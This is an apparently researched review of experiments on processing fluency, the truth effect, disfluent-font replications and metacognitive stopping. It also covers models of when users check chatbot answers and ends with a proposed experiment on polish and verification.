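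Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) proposes that people learn from experience to connect ease of processing with truth. If so, they should learn a different connection from different experience. In the key experiment, participants judged statements whose truth or falsity was obvious, such as the claim that Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher, and learned at once whether they were right. All the true statements were in faint print and all the false ones in clear print. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they accepted faint statements more often than clear ones, the opposite of the usual pattern.

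Another experiment tested whether the lesson would carry over to a different source of ease. Participants trained with print contrast then judged repeated and new statements. They tended to judge the new ones true more often, even though the training had not involved repetition. Unkelbach took this as evidence that ease feels similar whatever produces it, and that people can learn to interpret the feeling differently.

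Silva and colleagues found limits to this. In their first experiment, 45 students judged 60 obvious statements with feedback. The false statements were clearly printed for some students and repeated for others. Training with print reversed the usual preference for clearly printed statements, but students trained with repetition went back to accepting repeated statements more often as soon as the feedback stopped.

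In the second experiment by Silva and colleagues, 53 students learned to associate clear print with either falsehood or truth, then judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. Those who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood judged faint statements truer than clear ones. But they also judged repeated statements truer than new ones, so they had not applied the lesson to ease of processing in general. Silva and colleagues suggest that such training may leave the old association intact and add a new response for one setting.

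These experiments are small, and recent doubts about print contrast make the size of any natural contrast effect uncertain. The experiments still give reasonable evidence that people can learn to treat a visible feature of a text as a sign that it is false. It is less clear whether this changes how people respond to ease of processing itself.

### When good writing costs less effort

Readers also learn to treat good prose as a sign of accuracy, and language models could make that sign much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all documents are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones are well written. Then 67% of the well-written documents are accurate, so good writing is useful evidence. If language models raise those shares to 98% and 96%, only about 51% of the well-written documents are accurate, and good writing is almost no evidence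 of accuracy. A reader who still assumed 67% would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a loss of this kind in job applications on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

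Their analysis builds on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 signaling theory. A signal can separate able workers from less able ones if sending it takes the able ones less effort. Anyone could write a careful proposal, but only the more able workers would find it worthwhile. Before ChatGPT, this signal typically took very little time to send, with applicants spending an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying.

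A language model scored each proposal mainly on how closely it fitted the job post, including whether it showed that the applicant had understood the task. The scores also reflected whether the English was clear and mostly grammatical and the tone professional. On a subset of the proposals, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

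Before ChatGPT, improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

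Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Other visible information, such as a worker's reputation, could not replace the lost information because it explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. These figures estimate the effect of losing the information in proposals completely and do not measure actual hiring after 2022.

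The study is about the quality of workers rather than the truth of statements, and it measures tailoring more than polish. Still, it is good evidence that a written signal can quickly lose its value once software can produce it.

### Whether users could relearn the cue

The employers' behavior suggests that people can stop relying on such a cue within a couple of years. However, they may not have learned this from their own mistakes, because the average employer posted fewer than two of the jobs in the sample in each period. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. Some employers may have noticed that many proposals were now well tailored, or they may have used ChatGPT themselves and realized how little effort a good proposal took.

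A chatbot user could reason the same way about good prose and still find a smoothly worded claim more convincing than a clumsy one, since warnings about false statements reduce the truth effect only slightly. None of these experiments tested whether people who know how AI text is produced are less influenced by ease of processing.

Learning through feedback would also be harder for chatbot users than for the participants in the reversal experiments. Those participants learned within seconds whether each answer was right, and print contrast predicted truth perfectly. A teacher who puts the invented 27% on a slide may never hear about the error. Users also need to learn to ignore polish, rather than reverse the cue as the participants did, because polish does not show that an AI answer is false.

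Feedback could even strengthen the old association. If a chatbot's answers are nearly always polished and 95% of them are correct, a user who looks up 20 answers will find about 19 that are both polished and right. The user may learn to treat polish as a sign of truth, even though the wrong answers are just as polished. The user would need to compare polished answers with unpolished ones to discover that polish is uninformative, and chatbots produce few unpolished answers.

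People can apparently learn a new response for one setting while keeping the old one elsewhere, which may help. A user could then disregard good prose as a sign of truth in a chat window but still give it some weight in a colleague's handwritten letter. But AI text also appears in emails, reports and web pages, where readers may not know who or what wrote it and so cannot tell which response applies. Labelling AI text would help only if the label changed how readers judged the claims.

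## Whether ease of processing reduces analytic thinking

When a false claim is easy to process, people might accept it because it seems true or because they think less about it. Psychologists have often tested the second explanation by printing problems in hard-to-read fonts. One famous experiment suggested that such fonts improve reasoning, but much larger replications found no effect. Better evidence supports a related idea, that people stop thinking sooner when their first answer feels right.

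### Difficulty as a warning sign

In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) compare difficulty in processing text to a sad mood, which also seems to make people attend more closely to detail. Text that is easy to read feels familiar, so people tend to go with the first answer that comes to mind.

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed a slightly different explanation in 2007. People who struggle to read a problem may take this as a sign that the problem itself is hard, and so think about it more deeply.

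On either account, if the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% had been hard to read, the effort of reading it might have led the teacher to question how anyone measured memory in a poetry workshop.

People who find the Cognitive Reflection Test harder tend to score higher on it, as *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) points out. This earlier finding made it plausible that ease of processing reduces analytic thinking. But the reason could be that people who notice the trap in a problem both find it harder and are more likely to solve it.

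### The original font experiment

Alter's team gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students. In one of its three problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and students must work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but as Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain, the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

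Half the students got the test in clear black print and half in smaller, pale gray italics. The average score was 1.90 out of 3 with the clear print and 2.45 with the italics. If the font made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Malcolm Gladwell and Daniel Kahneman described the result in bestselling books.

Meyer's team later noticed that the whole difference between the font groups came from a single problem. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. In the hard-font group, 16 of the 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 in the easy-font group. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it.

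The students with the easy font therefore probably did unusually badly by chance. If they had solved the widget problem as often as other Princeton students, the difference in total scores would not have been statistically significant. On the bat-and-ball problem, which people often use to illustrate the effect, the students with the hard font did slightly worse than those with the easy font (75% correct versus 80%).

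### Replications with more than 7,000 people

Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) tested the font effect in three populations and found no significant benefit in any of them (*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*). Meyer and colleagues then pooled these results with those of the original experiment and 13 new ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Average score, easy font | Average score, hard font |
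|---|---|---|---|
| Alter and colleagues, Princeton students | 40 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| Thompson and colleagues, students in Israel | 150 | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Thompson and colleagues, Canadians recruited online | 282 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Thompson and colleagues, students in Saskatchewan | 164 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Meyer and colleagues, largest new experiment, online | 5,191 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| All 17 experiments | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

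Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the hard font. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from 0.06 fewer to 0.05 more correct answers per person, compared with a difference of 0.55 in the original experiment. One online experiment supplied about 70% of the participants, but an analysis that counted each experiment once also found no effect. People did find the hard font harder to read. In the largest experiment, they rated its difficulty at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for the easy font.

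Alter and colleagues replied to the early failures by suggesting that only people with high cognitive ability can benefit from extra thought. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways. In two experiments, they told participants afterward that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they evidently had the necessary ability. Before the hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the easy font and 2.45 with the hard one.

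Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether weak number skills had hidden any benefit of a hard-to-read font. In an experiment with 310 people, the font did not help with mathematical problems, however good people were with numbers, or with trick questions that needed no arithmetic. They combined their result with earlier ones and estimated an effect of −0.01 standard deviations. By their calculation, the combined data were about 150 times more likely if the font had no effect than if it helped.

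In the second experiment, with 311 people, a simple instruction to pay attention and reflect substantially raised the number of correct answers to the trick questions. This makes the lack of a font effect more convincing, because it shows that extra thought could improve performance on this kind of question.

### Slower answers that were no better

Hard fonts slowed people down a little. In the four experiments for which Meyer and colleagues had response times, people typically took 53 seconds with the hard font and 50 with the easy one. If response time measured analytic thinking, this difference would slightly support the theory.

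But pale italics take longer to read, and some people may have spent a moment wondering about the odd font. Other measures also showed no sign of deeper thought. People's pupils tend to widen during mental effort, but the hard font did not widen them. It also did not make people less confident in their answers, as it should have if they had mistaken the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem itself.

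Only people with the highest scores on a separate intelligence test spent extra time on the hard-to-read font, and the extra time did not improve their answers either. They may have used it to justify their first answer rather than question it. That would explain why neither accuracy nor confidence changed, but not why pupil size stayed the same.

Hard-to-read print may interfere with reasoning. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, asked 76 students whether conclusions followed logically from two statements, regardless of whether the conclusions were believable. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, accuracy was 74% with an easy font and 64% with a hard one. The hard font did not reduce students' reliance on believability. Alter's team had earlier reported that hard fonts improved reasoning on problems of this type. This study was one of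 five later attempts to reproduce that benefit, and only one of the five succeeded.

Hard-to-read fonts might still help when people are distracted. Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018), in *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, gave 64 people word puzzles. The font made no difference in a quiet room, but people solved more puzzles with the hard-to-read font when a recorded voice distracted them. The evidence is weak because this result only just reached statistical significance, and the difference between the quiet and noisy conditions did not.

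Meyer's team also found a possible effect of font on bets about American football. People tend to bet that the favorite will win by more than the margin bookmakers set, although this happens no more than half the time. Across about 12,400 participants, 61.5% bet on the favorite when the font was easy to read and 60.0% when it was hard. The difference was not quite statistically significant. It was clearest when the question was worded so that "yes" meant betting on the favorite, and almost absent when people chose between the two teams.

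### The Moses illusion

When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, even though they know the story is about Noah. This mistake, called the Moses illusion, resembles missing an error in a chatbot's answer more than the bat-and-ball problem does, because the reader has the knowledge to spot the error but does not use it.

Song and Schwarz gave 32 students the Moses question and an ordinary one, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. They warned the students that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told them to answer those with "can't say". Among students who read the questions in an easy-to-read font, 15 of 17 (88%) answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 8 of 15 (53%) among those who read them in a hard-to-read font.

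However, the hard font also reduced correct answers to the ordinary question, from 88% to 53%. Across both questions, 47% of answers were correct in each group. Another 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua (in the Bible, a great fish swallowed Jonah). The hard font again reduced mistaken answers, from 47% to 23%, but accuracy across this question and the ordinary one was 43% with the easy font and 45% with the hard one.

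So the hard font seems to have made students doubt their first answers, right or wrong. If awkward AI text had the same effect, users might question more true claims as well as more false ones.

Later results conflict. Meyer and colleagues put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. The font made no significant difference, with 69% answering "two" in the easy font and 66% in the hard one. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they did not warn people about faulty questions. A hard font may help only people who are already looking for errors, but no one has tested this by warning only some participants.

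In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) kept the warning and reproduced the effect. They tested 52 people online and excluded one who did not know the story. With the easy font, 23 of 25 people (92%) answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 (69%) with the hard font. If one more person with the hard font had answered "two", the difference would no longer have been significant by the same test, so the result is fragile. The small experiments that found an effect are weak evidence against the much larger one that did not, although the warning might explain why the results differ.

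### Feeling at ease before judging claims

Some researchers expect ease to increase analytic thinking instead, because an easy task may make people feel capable, which may lead them to examine information more carefully. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, Fort and Shulman tested both possibilities in 2024 with 1,019 people online.

Participants first did an easy or a difficult task. Some read an article about technology regulation written in simple or complicated words, and others had to list two or eight leaders of technology companies. Participants found the easy versions easier. Everyone then judged the same 20 statements, of which 12 were false.

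To measure how well people told true statements from false ones, Fort and Shulman used a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and F is the share of false statements they call true. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses gets a d′ of 0, and someone who accepts 69% of the true statements and 31% of the false ones gets about 1. The average was 0.98 after the easy tasks and 0.99 after the difficult ones, so ease made almost no difference to how well people told true statements from false ones.

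Fort and Shulman nevertheless emphasize an indirect benefit. People who reported more ease felt better able to understand current events, and people who felt more able were slightly more accurate. Fort and Shulman estimate that this indirect effect raised d′ by only 0.01 or 0.02. It also made people slightly more inclined to call statements true.

Even this small benefit is doubtful. Fort and Shulman asked people how able they felt only after the truth test, so finding the test easy may have made them feel more able. People who did the easy tasks also felt slightly less able, on average, than the others (4.73 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

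The experiment shows that a general feeling of ease probably has little effect on how well people judge the next thing they read. It does not test whether people scrutinize a claim less when the claim itself is easy to read, as AI answers usually are.

### How right a first answer feels

Experiments with the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook used in 2011, provide stronger evidence that people think less when their first answer feels right. According to *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013), people in these and later experiments spent longer reconsidering their first answer, and were more likely to change it, when it felt less right. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, someone who feels sure that the ball costs 10 cents will probably move on, while someone with a slight doubt may add up the prices.

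The feeling of rightness depends partly on how quickly a first answer comes to mind, which Thompson and colleagues call answer fluency and distinguish from perceptual fluency. In two experiments with logic and probability problems, faster first answers went with stronger feelings of rightness. So a problem printed in pale italics can still produce a quick, confident answer. This could help explain why the font experiments failed, since a hard-to-read font doesn't make "10 cents" come to mind more slowly once a person has read the problem.

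These results are mostly correlations. A difficult problem could cause a slow first answer, a weak feeling of rightness and a long period of thought, even if the feeling had no effect on how long people thought. De Neys also criticizes the assumptions that influential theories make about the switch from intuition to deliberation. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, give emotion a larger role in triggering that switch.

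Applying the findings to AI output requires a further assumption, because people in these experiments came up with their own first answers, whereas a chatbot supplies one. A reader may still have an immediate sense that the chatbot's answer is right, and clear prose could strengthen that sense. But so could confident wording, trust in the chatbot or agreement with the reader's existing beliefs. None of the experiments varied the prose of a ready-made answer and measured how long people thought about it.

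### When people stop thinking

People are usually less confident in answers that take them longer. This conflicts with the many theories in which people choose a level of confidence and keep working until they reach it, because they would then be about equally confident in quick and slow answers. These theories also imply that someone who never reaches the chosen level will go on thinking forever.

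Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, which has a falling target and a time limit, avoids both problems. Suppose a person starts with a target of 80% confidence and lowers it by 10 percentage points every 15 seconds. If their first answer feels 85% certain, they stop immediately. If it feels only 40% certain and their confidence rises by 5 points every 15 seconds, they stop after 40 seconds, at about 53%. They think for longer in the second case but end up less confident.

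Ackerman tested the model with 44 students who solved word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds. Their confidence tended to rise as they worked, but they were less confident in their slower answers. On some puzzles that they solved fairly quickly, they kept working when their early confidence averaged 33%, yet they submitted their slowest answers with the same average confidence.

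Another possible explanation is that people notice they have been slow and conclude that the answer is doubtful. Ackerman (2026) objects in *It's Time to Opt Out* that confidence should then depend very strongly on time, whereas the observed relationship is usually moderate. Both processes may occur. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov also applied the model outside the laboratory, to real web searches, with some success.

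Ackerman's newer work adds that people give up when their confidence falls below a certain level. Across three experiments with 596 people, the task and other conditions affected how often people gave up, but the confidence level at which they did so stayed about the same, whether they could say "don't know", skip the problem or ask for help.

Low confidence can lead people to seek help with a hard puzzle, but this rule works poorly when they are confident and wrong. On the word puzzles in an earlier experiment, people chose "I don't know" about 25% of the time, and 55% of the answers they did submit were correct. On misleading problems like the bat-and-ball problem, they chose it just 7% of the time, although only about 35% of their answers were correct.

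## How a feeling of ease could lower the estimated payoff of checking

Whether people check an answer may depend on how much a mistake would matter, as well as on how sure they feel. Ease of reading could therefore reduce checking by lowering what people expect to gain from it. This would fit experiments in which people accepted wrong AI advice less often when accuracy was rewarded or checking was easy. However, no published study appears to have measured whether easy reading lowers the expected gain, so this link is an inference.

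### How people might weigh mental effort

*The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) proposes that people decide how much mental effort to invest by weighing its likely rewards against its drawbacks. One example is the Stroop task, in which people might see the word "green" printed in red and have to name the print color. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the color takes cognitive control, which means pursuing a goal despite distraction or habit.

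People can direct control at different things and exert more or less of it. Shenhav and colleagues call each such option a control signal and define its expected value as:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state is the current situation, including the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation. The sum adds up the values of all possible outcomes, such as a correct response or an error, each multiplied by its probability. The cost rises with the amount of effort, and the person chooses the signal with the highest total.

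Suppose each correct color name earns 10 cents. Concentrating hard gives a 95% chance of success but feels as bad as losing 2 cents, while light effort gives a 70% chance and feels as bad as losing half a cent. Concentrating hard is then worth 7.5 cents and light effort 6.5 cents. If the reward drops to 4 cents, the values fall to 1.8 and 2.3 cents, so light effort becomes the better choice.

The cost term reflects evidence that people avoid mentally demanding tasks, sometimes giving up a reward to do so. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory and found that people exerted more control when the reward was larger and when their effort had more influence on whether they received it.

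### The same sum for checking an answer

A check pays off only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals the error. Its expected value is therefore:

V = p × d × L − C

- p is the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer contains an error.
- d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one.
- L is the loss that finding the error would avoid.
- C is the cost of the check in time and effort.

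Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a museum opens. They think there is a 10% chance that the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes. Looking at the museum's website takes 1.5 minutes and has a 60% chance of revealing an error if there is one, since the site may be out of date. The estimated payoff of checking is then V = 0.10 × 0.6 × 30 − 1.5 = +0.3 minutes, so the check is just worthwhile.

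Now suppose the answer is so well written that the user thinks the chance of an error is only 5%. V falls to 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 − 1.5 = −0.6 minutes, so the user skips the check. If the true error rate is still 10%, this is a mistake, because checking 100 such answers would take 150 minutes and save 180.

Checking is worthwhile when p is above C/(dL), which is 8.3% here, so a small drop in the believed chance of error, from 10% to 8%, would change the decision. But if an error would lose the user ten hours, for example through a missed flight, V would still be +16.5 minutes at p = 0.05. Polish should therefore matter most for answers that are only just worth checking.

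This also limits the harm. A user who estimates p at half its true value skips a check only if its real benefit, p × d × L, is less than twice the time it takes, C. The average loss from skipping it is then less than C, or 1.5 minutes in this example. The loss can be much larger if the user underestimates p by more than half, or if most of the harm from an error falls on someone else.

The formula leaves out some benefits of checking. In the original theory, the value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later. Checking an answer also helps the user learn how often the chatbot is wrong, which helps them decide whether to check later answers.

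People don't have to do this arithmetic consciously. *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* models people as learning from experience which features of a situation predict that control will be worthwhile. So users could learn to skip checks on polished answers without estimating p.

### Checking for longer or shorter

People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice with a formula from search theory. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it, so each extra minute adds less to the chance of finding the error than the one before.

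In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through loses 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, it is best to check each draft for about 12 minutes, which leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts. A worker who believes the rate is 5% checks for about 3.5 minutes less and lets through twice as many errors. Including the time later lost to those errors, the shorter check takes about 1.5 minutes more per draft, even though the work looks faster.

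Larger mistakes about the error rate lose much more time. Underestimating it tenfold loses about 33 minutes per draft, compared with about 7 for overestimating it tenfold.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer's instructions stated explicit costs, so this is not evidence about how people decide.

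### How polish could affect the other terms

Polish could also make errors harder to find. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for instance, RLHF made arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Readers might overestimate d for a quick reread because they feel they understand the text and would have noticed any mistake. In the example of the invented 27%, d was almost zero for rereading the summary but high for opening the paper.

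Checks that take little effort often have this weakness. Pyae points out that chatbot users can quickly consult other sources, generate a new answer or ask the system to explain its reasoning. All three have a low C, but a new answer or an explanation from the same model may repeat the error.

Ease of reading can also help people catch errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which putting explanations into a more readable format helped people detect errors. Fort and Shulman cite an experiment in which people who saw an easily understood health infographic were better at identifying false health news. Suppose the polished museum answer also has a clear layout that shortens the check from 1.5 minutes to 0.8. V is then +0.1 minutes even with p at 5%, so the user checks after all.

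The effect on L is more speculative. A finished look might lead readers to assume that any remaining errors are small, which would lower L. Or it might raise L, because people are more likely to send a finished-looking report to a client. So a feeling of ease could increase or reduce checking, depending on which terms it affects most.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Many answers are not worth checking. If the chatbot gave wrong opening hours only 2% of the time, checking them would take, on average, over a minute longer than it saved. Polish can also be a valid cue for deciding what to check. If 15% of a chatbot's clumsy answers and 5% of its polished ones contained errors, a user who checked only the clumsy answers would be relying on a real difference in accuracy. Polish misleads people only if it lowers their estimate of the chance of error by more than it lowers the actual chance.

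But users rarely know the true error rate. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), they tend to overestimate what language models know, which would make p too low regardless of polish. Lijo gives a rule for how much evidence a user needs before they stop checking. In the museum example, 35 thorough checks in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 8.3% threshold. Lijo's lower threshold of 0.85% would require 352 such checks.

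Most people probably stop checking sooner. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models a user's belief about an assistant's reliability as a weighted average of what they have heard about it and what they have seen. Suppose a user hears that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and gives that figure as much weight as ten answers they have seen. After three correct answers, the user's estimate of the error rate falls to 1/13, or 7.7%, and checking the museum's hours no longer seems worthwhile. A run of correct answers can therefore lead a user to stop checking even if polish has no effect on them.

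A decision can also be reasonable for the person who makes it but harmful to others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe workers who weigh the benefits and drawbacks to themselves without bias. In one of their numerical examples, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker may therefore skip checks that the institution would want. The researchers also find that a small difference in the ability to spot errors can produce an abrupt change from checking AI output to accepting it unchecked.

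The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that checking can use up the hours that AI saves. It also mentions a March 2026 paper which found that service workers who did not validate AI content skipped this step mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. If no one will notice a mistake, it does the worker little harm, so L is small however the text reads.

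### Habit, belief and effort avoidance

Some people may copy the answer out of habit, without weighing whether to check it, just as others routinely check. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes how the theory could account for this by treating habit as the default, which continues unless control seems worth the effort. But if a habit is strong enough, changes in stakes may have little effect at first.

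A second possibility is that the reader simply believes the claim and never considers that it might be wrong, so they don't weigh whether to check it. This resembles the case where p is zero and no value of L justifies a check. Or people may dislike mental effort so much that they avoid it whatever they could gain.

These accounts make different predictions about checking:

| Account | Answer becomes easier to read | Errors become more costly | Checking becomes easier |
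|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Less checking if p falls, mainly for answers only just worth checking | More checking | More checking |
| Habit | Little change | Little change at first | Little change at first |
| Plain belief | Less checking | Little change, unless the stakes raise doubt | Little change |
| Effort avoidance | Little change | Little change | More checking |

Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) point out that performance on some tasks seems surprisingly unaffected by incentives. They cite a 2021 study by Enke and others in which incentives led people to spend more time on simple decisions but did little to reduce their errors. The extra time suggests that people were willing to try harder but did not know how to do better.

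Experiments with AI advice support the expected-payoff account more directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, but not in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.

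In the fourth study, with 114 people, a larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Effort avoidance alone cannot explain this result. But mazes are unusually easy to check because a person can trace the path on the screen.

### Stakes without feedback

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the stakes independently of other factors. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was usually wrong. In some groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

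The third of these studies had 843 participants, who were reminded of the stakes before every question. Those with access to AI asked for advice on 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and on 4.5 when it was. The stakes also raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%. With the same stakes but no AI, people declined 41%. The stakes therefore mattered, but much less than the presence of an AI answer.

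The previous study, which asked for confidence ratings, suggests why. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI access and money at stake were right 17% of the time, but their average confidence was 73.5, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. If these ratings represent percentage chances, people with AI access didn't ignore the payoff but overestimated their chance of being right. The payoff explanation fits people without AI less well, since they declined only 21% of questions despite their low average confidence.

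### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation for each answer.

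In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People who could consult it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

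The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would help. Of the 450 participants, 238 received 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the wrong AI answers they consulted, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had not merely become more suspicious of the AI.

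Both changes fit the checking formula, because money raises L and feedback can raise p by showing that the chatbot is often wrong. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The small effects of money in the film studies suggest that feedback may have mattered more, but the tasks were very different.

The results for time pressure fit less well. A 30-second limit per problem should make careful thought harder, but people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). The limit did make them less likely to reject a wrong answer and then find the right one.

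Some participants who followed a wrong answer may still have thought about the problem, reached the same answer themselves and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that naturally come to mind, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Accuracy was 14 points lower among people given wrong answers by the chatbot than among people without it, and that difference is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 80% who followed it.

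Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident output makes people less likely to scrutinize it. But they did not vary fluency, so their experiments cannot show whether people would have resisted clumsier answers more. They also say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since relying on a system that performs better than the user can be the best choice.

### An experiment that could test the link

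A few studies come close to a direct test. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) let people verify a language model's answers by opening links or searching the web, and varied how the answers displayed uncertainty. One display led to more agreement with the AI, and a different one led to less checking. *Chat but Verify* varied how conversational a chatbot was and what options 477 people had for verifying its false claims. A more conversational style increased trust, but a conversational style is not the same as ease of reading.

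Neither study asked people to estimate p while varying only how easy the answers were to read. Many other studies do not measure checking. Blanchard and colleagues sort studies of AI errors by what they measured, and several in their table recorded only reliance.

A direct test would start with a set of short AI answers, each written in an easy-to-read and a hard-to-read version with the same facts, length, layout and expressed confidence. The same share would be wrong in both versions. A separate group would rate the answers beforehand to confirm that the versions differed in ease but not in how confident they sounded. Each participant would see only easy or only hard answers, because alternating between them would make ease more noticeable than it is in normal chatbot use.

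Researchers could measure p by asking participants to bid for a check. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs a participant $1 and a paid check always reveals any error (d = 1). The most a person should pay is then p × L, so someone who would pay up to 5 cents presumably sees a 5% chance of error. To encourage honest bids, the researchers would draw a random price and sell the check at that price only if the bid was at least as high. If people bid 10 cents for a check on the hard version and 5 cents on the easy one, ease would have halved their estimate of p.

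Asking for bids could itself make people suspicious, just as asking them to judge truth at the first reading reduced the truth effect. Half of the participants would therefore make no bids. Instead, they could open each answer's source after a short wait, and the researchers would record how often they did.

The experiment would also vary the loss from an error, the length of the wait and the error rate participants are told at the start. Trattner proposes using stated error rates to change how reliable an assistant seems. Varying the stated rate matters because ease might lower both p and checking without one causing the other. If a higher stated rate raised both the bids and the number of sources opened, that would strengthen the case that p affects checking.

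The experiment would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in checking from 50% to 45%, if each person made a single decision. More decisions per person would reduce that number, but only if people did not fall into a routine of checking every answer or none.

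## Experiments on how people judge polished, long or confident AI answers

People tend to believe an AI answer more when it is longer or sounds more confident, even if it is no more likely to be right. The evidence is strong for confident wording and fairly good for length. It is much weaker for polish, because studies that changed the style of an answer usually changed its content too. Few of these experiments recorded whether people checked the answers, and none varied only how easy a written answer was to read.

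### Longer explanations

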